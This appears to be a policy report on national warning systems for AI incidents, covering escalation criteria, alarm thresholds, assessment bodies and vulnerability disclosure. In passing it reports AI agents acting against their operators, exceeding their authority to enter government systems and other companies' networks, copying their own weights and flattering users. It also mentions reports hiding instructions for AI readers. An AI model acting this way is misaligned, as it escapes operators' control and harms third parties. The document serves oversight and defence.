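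Finally, attackers can exploit the rule. A group that knows staff will disconnect the pumps after any flagged report can cause a disconnection by sending a convincing false report. The exact thresholds should therefore be confidential, and staff should automatically take only those measures that the country can tolerate if the alarm is false.

### Eight criteria and ten cases

Gomez and colleagues looked at the opposite error, in which a rule fails to flag a serious incident. They built a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, using features that recur in the incident rules of other fields, such as public health and finance.

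| Criterion | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the event? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave secure storage, or did the developer lose control? | Escalate, even without harm |
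| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised type, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? | Counts towards escalation |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it take more than one country? | Escalate if the harm is also severe |
| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate |
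| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that others share? | Alert |

"Escalate" means countries must coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. For each of ten incidents, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have triggered, at which step, and on what evidence. They then varied the details of the cases to see when the answer would change.

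| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored espionage with AI help; mass production of non-consensual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; data poisoning involving several AI agents |
| Alert (2) | A database left exposed by a platform for AI agents; an autonomous agent that pursued its own strategy against its operators' intentions |
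| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use ricin, a poison; military targeting with AI; a credible warning sign that nobody escalated |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage case, which immediately met the third criterion. The exposed database did little damage, but it met the near-miss criterion because someone could have exploited it to cause severe or catastrophic harm.

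The deepfake and psychological harm cases are less convincing successes. Gomez and colleagues report that both were escalated for severity once the fourth criterion had grouped many small harms together, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the written scale. The assessors seem to have relied on their own judgement that the total harm was severe, and another team might have discarded both cases.

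Two of the discarded cases would matter to any national warning desk. An alleged poison plot needs a police response even if no other country has to act, so a government that adopts these criteria should add a "national" result between "alert" and "discard".

A larger limitation is that the test included no harmless reports. It therefore shows which of the 5 serious reports in 1,000 the criteria might miss, but not how many of the other 995 they would wrongly flag. Anyone planning to use the criteria should first try them on a few hundred routine reports.

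The Medicare breach is a useful eleventh case. If loss of control means only that an agent exceeded its authority, the breach meets the third criterion and is escalated immediately. If it also means that the operators could not stop the agent, the breach probably counts as a near miss instead and triggers an alert, since other governments' portals might have had the same weakness. Under either definition, OpenAI's email would have gone beyond Services Australia on the day staff read it.

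Gomez and colleagues also identify four general design patterns that make rules miss incidents. All four arise because a trigger depends on definitions, and definitions depend on data that somebody holds, so a gap in either means that some incidents raise no alarm.

### Rules that wait for harm

A developer may see that someone has copied its model's weights, or that the model is guiding a user towards a weapon. Any resulting harm happens where the developer cannot see it. Under a rule that requires confirmed harm, the developer would therefore have to wait for confirmation it may never get. Gomez and colleagues find this problem in both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and the legal texts mostly support them.

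SB 53 is even narrower than their main analysis suggests. They write that a theft of weights counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The definition that governs developers' reports, in AGORA's copy of the law, leaves out property damage. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground.

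The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as one that involves harm, but under *Article 73* a company must report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" that its AI system was the cause. The European Commission's *Article 20* also requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities when they learn that a system presents a risk, even if nobody has been hurt. But this duty applies only from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

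Neither article does much about frontier models, because both concern high-risk systems, such as those that help to run critical infrastructure. The European Commission (2025) expressly left general-purpose AI (GPAI) models out of its draft guidance on reporting serious incidents. Developers that signed the voluntary code of practice have a broader duty and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of a model's weights. The code itself, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also counts a model copying its own weights as such a breach. Gomez and colleagues name SB 53's clause on deceptive models as the only current trigger that needs no confirmed harm. That is right for binding rules on frontier models, but it overlooks this part of the code.

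Their remedy is a short list of events that officials must always escalate, modelled on the rules for disease. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza goes to the WHO at once, whatever the context. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
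- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

Under WHO's *International Health Regulations*, a country must notify if its officials answer yes to at least two questions on the form. If there are fewer yeses, the officials are instructed to reassess when they know more. An AI desk should adopt the same instruction. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue, and a duty to reconsider after the outage of 5 July might have changed the outcome.

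Gomez and colleagues would list an event if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the damage. A fourth condition seems necessary, that staff can recognise the event reliably. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and since the disease no longer occurs naturally, one case is always alarming. "Loss of developer control" is much vaguer and would produce more false alarms.

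European financial regulation offers a more precise model. Under the rules that Grace GRC reproduces, malicious access to the systems behind a financial company's critical functions always counts as a major incident. A government desk might apply the same rule whenever an AI agent enters a government system without permission, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia described.

### Rules that take one event at a time

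At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfakes an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but that millions of them together reach 4 or 5. SB 53 has no provision for adding up such cases. California's office will publish a yearly summary of incidents from 2027, but it will be anonymised and too infrequent to reveal a pattern in time.

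They are not quite right that the AI Act has no such provision either, because Article 73 also requires reports of a "widespread infringement". The European Commission's text defines this to include unlawful acts with common features that one operator commits at the same time in at least three member states, and the acts need only be likely to cause harm. But the reporting duty again falls on providers of high-risk systems. The code of practice lets developers put several similar incidents into one report, but each must already be serious, so this reduces paperwork but does not help detect incidents.

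The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in the EU's financial sector, has a better rule. Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident (Springlex, *Article 8 Major incidents*). EU cybersecurity law has a similar rule (Springlex, 2024). The word "apparent" is useful because it lets staff group incidents before an investigation has finished.

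In May 2026 Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test, and in June an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. Both incidents involved an agent that could reach outside systems while nobody was stopping it. If a government had received prompt reports of both, it could have grouped them about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A bank groups its own incidents, but this pattern ran across two developers, so only a body that receives reports from all developers could have seen it.

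Grouping incidents by root cause creates false alarms if the cause is defined too broadly. "The model made a mistake", for example, would connect almost every incident. Gomez and colleagues use three types of cause (technical, capability and contextual) with different time limits. A desk could start more simply by grouping only incidents that one specific fix would have prevented.

### Thresholds that nobody can measure

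The AI Act counts a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. To apply this, a developer would have to list all those laws, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, are easy to measure but miss many incidents, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

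Those figures define a "catastrophic risk", which is only one of SB 53's four grounds for reporting an incident, so they are less central to the law than this criticism suggests. Still, the example breach would probably not meet any of the four.

DORA again takes a middle course by setting several thresholds that a company can check in its own records: more than 10% of clients or more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states affected, and losses above €100,000. In general, an incident that affects a critical service is major if it meets two of these thresholds. An AI desk could use the same structure with different measures, such as the number of outside systems an agent entered and the hours it was active before anyone noticed.

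### Harm without a beginning

Some harms are ongoing, with no clear start or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations and found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, though the share was rising. An alarm triggered by the presence of such harm would never stop, but if its presence doesn't trigger an alarm, nobody will hear about it.

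Gomez and colleagues suggest raising the alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally. Banks already compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The first step for AI would be to agree on categories. OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but differ, so no one can add them together.

Suppose a desk normally receives 20 reports a week of AI agents using credentials that nobody gave them. The number will vary by chance. If the reports are independent, an alarm set at 30 reports a week will sound about once a year even when the underlying rate hasn't changed, and one set at 34 about once in seven years. If the true rate doubles to 40, the alarm at 34 has about an 85% chance of sounding in the first week. If the rate rises only to 26, the chance is less than 10% in any given week, so the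 desk also needs to compare totals over longer periods.

A desk that watches many rates will have more false alarms. If it watches 50 counts and each gives a false alarm once in seven years, it will have one about every seven weeks. Where it can, the desk should count reports per agent in use, so that growing use alone does not set off an alarm. It should also keep an old baseline alongside the current one, because if it compares new counts only with a baseline it updates every week, it can miss a slow deterioration.

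### Alarm fatigue and fear of embarrassment

People who receive many false alarms stop responding to real ones. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

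Professionals also dismiss real alarms. In late 2013 security software at Target, a US retailer, detected malicious code that thieves had installed on its network. The company's team judged that the alert did not need immediate follow-up, and the thieves took about 40 million card numbers. An analyst who works with the screen described earlier and closes every flagged report unread will be right 92% of the time, which makes the habit hard to break.

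Fatigue can make a less sensitive screen the better choice. If tired staff dismiss a third of the real incidents among their 54 flagged reports, they act on 3 of the year's 5. With a stricter screen that catches only 80% of serious reports but wrongly flags just 1% of the others, they would have 14 reports to review. If they read them all carefully, they would act on 4 of the 5 incidents.

But a threshold can also be too high because the person who sets it is afraid of looking foolish. Newspapers can name the person who raised a false alarm, whereas many people usually share the blame for a missed warning. Suppose an official would dislike the embarrassment of a needless disconnection as much as losing $500,000. The embarrassment comes only if the report was wrong, so cutting off the pumps now costs $20,000 + (1 − p) × $500,000 on average. That is less than p × $2 million only when p is above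 about 21%, compared with 1% when embarrassment is left out. The official will therefore ignore every report that has passed only the first screen, and may sincerely believe that this is cautious.

This problem is worse for companies. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code of practice largely leaves developers to judge whether a near miss is important enough to report, although they have the strongest commercial reason to decide it is not.

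The person on duty should therefore not set the threshold. A government can write it down beforehand, have a senior official sign it, and promise that nobody will be penalised for a false alarm that met it. It also has to measure missed incidents, or the threshold will gradually rise in response to false alarms, which are easier to see. To measure misses, the desk can slip realistic test reports into its own queue, with a safeguard that stops them before anyone disconnects a pump. If staff escalate only 12 of 20 test reports, the desk is probably missing a large share of the real incidents too. Checking a random sample of dismissed reports would not work, because in the example only about one in 1,900 is serious.

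## Who receives, assesses and passes on a warning

A written threshold has no effect until a report reaches someone who will apply it. In the water company example, intake, assessment and decision took 24 of the 65 hours. If they had taken six, the company would have cut its remote access at hour 47, 13 hours before the pumps stopped, even if detection and reporting had been no faster.

### From the first call to a decision

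A government could divide a six-hour limit for its most urgent reports like this. The times are illustrative.

| Step | Time limit | Choice to make | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 15 minutes | One address for all reports, or one for each agency | Unopened messages; senders who have to ring twice |
| Triage | 15 minutes | Order of arrival, or severity and time | Staff mark nearly everything urgent; severe but slow reports keep getting older |
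| Technical verification | 2 hours | Check before passing the report on, or while passing it on | Reports stay "under investigation" past the limit |
| Joint assessment | 2.5 hours | Negotiate one view, or record dissent | Ministers get competing papers, or one that commits to nothing |
| Decision | 1 hour | A committee, or one named official | Replies such as "noted", with no action and no reason |

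Staffing one intake seat around the clock takes five or six people, allowing for leave and training. Even then, a report can go unread for up to a day if it goes to an inbox that staff check once a day, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did. Every sender should therefore get an acknowledgement from a named person, and know to ring a second number if none arrives within 15 minutes. That way, someone outside the government will notice when intake fails. The duty officer should also ring the sender back on a number already on file, since an attacker may send a false report.

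American developers can currently report an incident to several federal agencies. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes federal guidance from October 2026 under which developers send CISA any cybersecurity reports the law requires. The guidance also asks them to tell both the Commerce Department's AI centre and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company could call for reports to all three, but staff responding in the middle of the night might easily tell only one. The simplest remedy is a shared log, where the agency that receives a report enters it for the others to see. The log would need a common format, which participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

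Triage should answer how bad the event could get and how soon.

| | Harm possible within a day | Harm probably further off |
|---|---|---|
| Could be destabilising | The six-hour process, day or night | Joint assessment within a week, by staff who do not handle urgent reports |
| Probably limited | Phone the likely victim and log the call | Weekly review for patterns |

Staff who don't yet know how serious a report is should put it in the top row. Serious but non-urgent reports, which include most strategic warnings, are the easiest to neglect. Staff who also handle live intrusions will keep putting off a finding that a new model can take over hospital networks until somebody uses the model, so such findings need their own staff. FAS suggests adapting a system that CISA uses for software flaws. CISA staff answer a few fixed questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw,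 and the answers lead to one of four instructions, ranging from "track" to "act".

Who can verify a report depends on its content. An AI institute can test whether a model has a certain ability, a CERT can examine a server, and often only the developer has the logs. These checks can take days, so the assessors should get a copy of the report marked "unverified" straight after triage. The checkers should hand over whatever findings they have at the end of the two hours.

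The joint assessment can be a single page that covers what happened, what could follow, how sure the analysts are and where they disagree. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an attack on the national benefits website at 10% and another puts it at 60%. The average is 35%, just above the 30% at which taking the site offline was justified in the earlier example, so an official who sees only the average will take it offline. If the page gives both figures, the official will ask why they differ, and may find that one analyst has read a log that the other has not.

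That official should be one person, with a named deputy on call at every hour of the week. Within an hour of receiving a warning, they must act, decline to act or set a time to review it, and give their reason in writing. This will not close the warning-response gap, but it prevents the official from dismissing a warning by ignoring it. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop expected some automated attacks and agent failures to unfold faster than people can respond, so the official has to approve measures for those in advance.

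### Finders, coordinators and defenders

The FAS memo offers a model of who should do this work in the United States. It divides the participants into three groups:

- finders, who first notice a dangerous capability, such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers;
- coordinators, who collect the reports, sort them and send them on;
- defenders, who can reduce the threat or use the capability for protection, such as government agencies and AI companies.

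The memo was written before 2025 and relied on reports that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required from developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The memo also said there was no immediate concern that the models available then could meaningfully help attackers, but there is now such concern about cyberattacks.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wanted Congress to give a coordinating office $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. It expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies. These figures cover only reports of capabilities, so an office that also took incident reports would probably need more money. The office would pass each report to the lead agency for that type of threat, which would run a working group with companies and outside experts. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, responsibility would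 pass to the President and the National Security Council. A government that copies this system should add a threshold for escalation that doesn't depend on deaths.

The memo named four agencies that could host the office and favoured the first. The last column of the table draws largely on Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, written soon after Trump's Executive Order 14409 and a companion memorandum on national security.

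| Candidate | Why FAS considered it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | It already received the reports, and knew AI hardware from export controls | Neither document gives it a task |
| US AI Safety Institute | It understood AI safety and was not part of a regulator | Renamed twice; the order only requires others to consult its parent agency |
| CISA | It already ran the exchange of cyber threat information | Has operational duties, but lost about a third of its staff in a year |
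| An Energy Department office for new technologies | It had links to secret test facilities and nuclear experts | The order gives the department no task; the memorandum gives it several |

The closest thing to a coordinator that the government has since set up is a clearinghouse, which the order puts under the Treasury rather than in any of these places. The clearinghouse works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and decide which repairs go out first. That covers the cyber part of FAS's plan. The order created nothing similar for biology, so a company whose model turned out to be good at designing pathogens would have to work out for itself whom to tell.

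### The bodies that assess warnings

Britain has gone furthest in setting up a joint assessment. On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it sits inside MI5 and gets help from specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency, which deals with organised crime. McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth" in place of competing departmental views.

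LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* describes AITAC's task as assessing the risks from developing AI. Ministers, the police and the agencies that lend AITAC staff presumably remain responsible for the response. MI5's older centre for terrorism works this way, setting the national threat level without asking ministers and leaving others to decide what to do about it.

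This separation is valuable because a department that would have to pay for a shutdown has a reason to find the threat unlikely. But assessors who don't know which measures are available may answer the wrong question. For example, they may report that a threat is "significant" when an official who will act above 30% needs to know whether the probability is above 30%. The officials who hold the powers should therefore give the assessors their thresholds in advance.

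The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science ministry, supplies much of the technical knowledge. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) puts the institute's budget at about $88 million a year and says it has priority access to more than $2 billion worth of national computing. AITAC's budget is not public, because Britain publishes a single figure for its three main intelligence agencies.

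The American institute was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until a recent order told federal bodies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The coordinating office FAS proposes would alone use four-fifths of the institute's $10 million in annual funding. CNAS cites three independent analyses that recommend between $59 million and $100 million a year.

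According to the Washington Examiner, President Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's office already combines the work of the American intelligence agencies, so the force could become a counterpart to AITAC. But if the force also makes policy, it will lose the benefit of keeping assessment separate from response.

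The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Companies must by law report incidents to it, and it can demand documents. Neither the British nor the American institute has these powers. But the office may also fine the companies that report to it. It has no intelligence service of its own, so it has to ask member states whether a hostile government is behind an attack.

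### An intelligence host or a civilian one

Americans are already arguing about which agency should do this work. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others want a civilian agency, not the NSA, to evaluate models under Executive Order 14409.

The best argument for having an intelligence agency handle warnings is its access to intelligence that a civilian office would never see. When a developer reports that someone has used its model to probe a power company, the agency may be able to use intercepted messages to connect the account to a foreign government. The agency can also protect a company's secrets, and its staff are used to working at night.

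Secrecy makes it harder to warn people outside the intelligence agencies. The engineer who can disconnect a pump, for example, usually has no security clearance. Agencies partly solve this by writing a short version without the secret sources at the foot of the report, which the recipient can cut off and pass on. An assessment centre should write this version first, because it is the one that can reach the people able to prevent harm.

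Which host companies trust more may depend on what they fear. A civilian institute that cannot fine them is less threatening than a regulator, which is why FAS counted this in the AI Safety Institute's favour. An intelligence agency does not issue fines either, but a developer with foreign customers may not want them to know that it shares information with the NSA. A developer in Paris or Beijing would probably not report to the NSA at all.

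The civilian host is clearly better for public accountability. Outsiders could reconstruct the Australian government's nine days of delay because a minister tabled the emails and messages in parliament. If the report had gone to an intelligence agency, most of those messages would probably have stayed secret, and nobody outside would know that the inbox was the problem. Britain's freedom of information law does not apply to MI5. A parliamentary committee oversees the agency, but much of what the committee learns is also secret.

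A government can split the work between a civilian office and an intelligence centre, since they are good at different steps. The civilian office, which companies and victims can ring, can handle intake and technical verification, while the intelligence centre, with civilian staff on loan, can handle joint assessment. The main risk is then that a civilian report might get lost in a classified system during the handover. If a rule required the centre to answer the civilian office within the time limit, even if only to say "no further action", the office would notice when a report had been lost.

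### When AI does the assessing

Earlier in 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which published it on 18 September and cited four anonymous sources. Other accounts also rely on CNN, and the Pentagon has not commented, so the details depend on what those four people knew.

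Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as material for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, officials looked at the underlying information only shortly before the operation, and it is not known what checks the report had passed before then.

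This was a military case, but a civilian assessment centre could make the same mistake during routine work. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because readers are more likely to assume that someone has already checked a report in the usual format than a chatbot's answer. An assessment should therefore show which sentences a model wrote and link each factual claim to its source, and a person should open each source before passing the assessment on.

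A second agency's agreement may not help if both agencies use the same model. Suppose each misreads 5% of the 995 harmless reports a year in the earlier example. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same report two or three times a year. If they share half their mistakes, this will happen about 25 times, and if they share all of them, about 50 times. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article that uses the term "synthetic consensus" for agreement that looks independent but comes partly from shared systems. The article expects American agencies to rely on the same underlying models, so an official who hears that three agencies agree should ask which models they used.

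Models also tend to give users the answers they want. Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the Chinese army's newspaper has warned about models that endorse blatant errors to suit the user. If an analyst asks whether a cargo could be nuclear, the question itself makes a yes more likely. The analyst would do better to give the evidence to a fresh session and ask for the most likely innocent explanation, without revealing their own view.

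Officials who use an AI model to assess a warning may be using the model that the warning is about. A government should not use a developer's model to judge whether any of that developer's models has deceived anyone. It should also assume that some reports contain hidden instructions for any AI model that reads them.

AI is still worth using. A model can translate a report, find similar ones and suggest a priority within seconds, which helps when only one person is on duty. A sensible limit is to let the model move reports up the queue but allow only a person to move them down or close them.

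### Exercises and planted reports

Most published exercises have tested the last steps of the chain. The Institute for Security and Technology drew on two tabletop exercises for its work on loss of control. Its *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario in which participants played US departments and agencies and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference and weak infrastructure followed, then hints that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks.

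The evidence in this scenario can be read in several ways, and the warning would go to a different agency under each. The AI institute would handle a loss of control, the intelligence agencies would handle foreign interference, and CISA would handle a threat to the power grid. Triage staff who must choose one agency will sometimes choose the wrong one, so they should be able to alert several at once, as long as they name one to lead.

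RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acted as American policymakers in a scenario where China stirred up anger about AI and lost jobs, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. They also found that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends naming a lead in advance for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. These findings reflect players' views in an invented scenario, and such short games cannot show how long real agencies would take. But they suggest that a warning desk should send out a warning about what is happening before it knows who is responsible.

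European governments have run similar sessions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in an AI crisis. Such exercises teach senior people what they may have to decide, but they don't test whether a warning would have reached them, because the players are told of the crisis at the start of the session.

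An exercise that CISA held in June 2024 came closer to testing the middle of the warning chain. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes it as the first federal exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours working through how they would share information about an attack on a system that used AI. But they were all in the same room, so the exercise did not test most of the ways a message can be lost or misdirected.

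A government should also send test reports through the whole chain without telling the people on duty, because reports that a desk adds to its own queue test only that desk. A controller writes a realistic report, arranges for a developer's on-call staff to send it, and records when it reaches each desk. Some reports should arrive on a Sunday night, some should put an alarming fact under a dull heading, and some should be harmless, so that staff cannot pass by escalating everything. The test also benefits the developer, since the October guidance recommends that companies hold their own drills, according to National Law Review.

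Frequent small tests reveal more than a large annual one. A reporting chain that loses one report in ten has a 28% chance of passing 12 monthly tests, but only about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 weekly ones. A weekly test can stop at triage and take a few minutes of staff time. A 60-minute role-play about a failing AI system, like the one from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the American intelligence agencies, is a useful way to test the later steps. A government could run one every quarter, with a running clock and the official who would actually make the decision. At least one should take place while that official is on a plane, to test whether the deputy knows that the decision is now theirs.

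## Civilian measures that can be taken before harm occurs

An official with an hour to respond to a warning needs a list of possible measures, with the legal basis of each already checked. The table lists measures from mild to severe. The lead times are rough estimates of how long each measure takes to start working.

| Measure | Legal basis | Lead time needed | Cost | Reversibility | Main side effect |
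|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice to those at risk | Usually none needed | Minutes to hours | A little staff time | Officials can correct a notice but not take it back | Leaks |
| Coordinated repair of software flaws | Voluntary cooperation; binding directives for US federal agencies | Weeks to write a fix, days to install it | Engineers' time and short outages | High, since operators can undo a bad fix | The fix shows attackers where the flaw was |
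| Public advisory | A cyber agency's general power to give advice | Hours | Low for the government, sometimes high for those who follow it | A retraction reaches only some readers | Attackers read it too |
| Correcting fabricated material | Ordinary public statements; platforms' own rules | Hours for a correction, weeks for a campaign in advance | Low | High | People start to doubt genuine material |
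| Limits on who may use a model | The developer's terms of use; US export controls | Hours to days | Lost sales and interrupted work | High | Defenders lose access too |
| Delayed release or paused training | In the United States, the developer's own decision | Minutes to stop a run, days to postpone a release | Idle computers and lost revenue | High, except for the lost time | Rivals catch up |
| Withdrawal from the market | The EU's AI Act | Probably weeks | Very high for the developer and its customers | High for a hosted model, none for downloaded copies | Services built on the model stop |

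### Private notice

Private notice is a call or message to the people likely to be harmed. For example, a water company needs to know if someone is probing its pumps, but it gains nothing from the whole country knowing. Private notice also takes so little effort that governments can use it even when the evidence is weak.

A vulnerability report is useless if nobody reads it, and even a cyber agency can miss one. In 2026 a researcher found internal keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem from a journalist on 15 May, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Two months later, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge such reports within two or three business days. That is reasonable for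 an ordinary flaw but could be too slow in the water company's case, where the pumps would have stopped after 60 hours.

Notices also leak, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, a notice sent to 20 organisations has an 18% chance of getting out, and one sent to 200 has an 87% chance. A government should therefore notify organisations in stages, starting with those that have to build the fix.

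### How the PHP repair leaked

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In August 2026 the security companies Calif and Wiz separately found, with the help of AI, two flaws in it that could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit.

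PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, and OpenAI and other companies helped test them. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* describes two months of quiet coordination with participants including CISA, the White House and foreign partners. The maintainers planned to release the fixes on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. The timeline below comes mostly from the PHP Foundation's account, as summarised in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

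| Time (UTC) | What happened | Hours since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on a forum and social media | 0 |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward by a day | 4.5 |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack | 5 |
| 21 October, about 05:00 | Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, turns on protection for its customers | 14 |
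| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases its fixed version early | 16.7 |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes | 23 |

A consultant who wanted to help others prepare was one of the first people to post the numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the consultant's contact had said there was no embargo, and had heard the same from someone else, so the restriction had been lost at least two people earlier. Security teams already have an easy remedy in the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that tell each recipient how far they may pass a message on. The label has to be in the message because people forget to repeat it.

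The early protections are harder to judge. Attackers can compare a fixed program with the old one to find the flaw, and can send test requests to a filter to work out what it blocks. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* therefore argues that a visible protection before the agreed date amounts to disclosure. Fastly competes with Cloudflare, but the technical point is sound. However, Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempted attacks about four days before the disclosure. If attackers already knew of the flaw, secrecy mainly kept defenders from learning about it.

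More embargoes on security flaws will end early as AI makes it easier for several people to find the same flaw. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone hostile finds a flaw, the chance that this happens during a 60-day embargo is 45%, compared with 26% for a 30-day embargo. The people who coordinate a repair should therefore agree in advance on what would end the embargo, and have a fix ready to release quickly. PHP's maintainers did this fairly well, releasing the fix 23 hours after the leak.

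Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and millions later. Most failed because attackers had to adapt the method to each target's version and settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* reports that the earliest attacks the security company Check Point found on its own products date from 30 October, nine days after the fix.

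Those nine days were the main benefit of the repair, but only for people who used them. On 26 October CISA ordered federal agencies to install the fixes by 29 October, one day before the Check Point attacks began. Nobody could set such a deadline for most private servers. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that by 19 November more than half of the 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, and hackers with suspected links to China had breached a network affiliated with the US government. Lee's *PHP vulnerabilities* called the repair the most significant victory so far for defenders in the age of AI, which still seems about right if criminals would otherwise have found the flaws first.

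### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The United States now has a permanent body for this kind of repair, the Treasury's clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the clearinghouse to confirm flaws, rank repairs, help distribute fixes, and coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not duplicate work.

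The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It sorts incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes those that qualify to VINCE, CISA's existing system for coordinating repairs, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

The main criticism is that Gold Eagle speeds up the wrong step. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who says the bottleneck was always the people and processes needed to fix bugs. Suppose volunteers can repair 60 flaws a month, and AI tools send them 300 reports a month, half of them duplicates. Removing the duplicates saves a lot of reading, but the backlog still grows by 90 flaws a month. Sorting the reports does help the volunteers choose which 60 flaws to repair.

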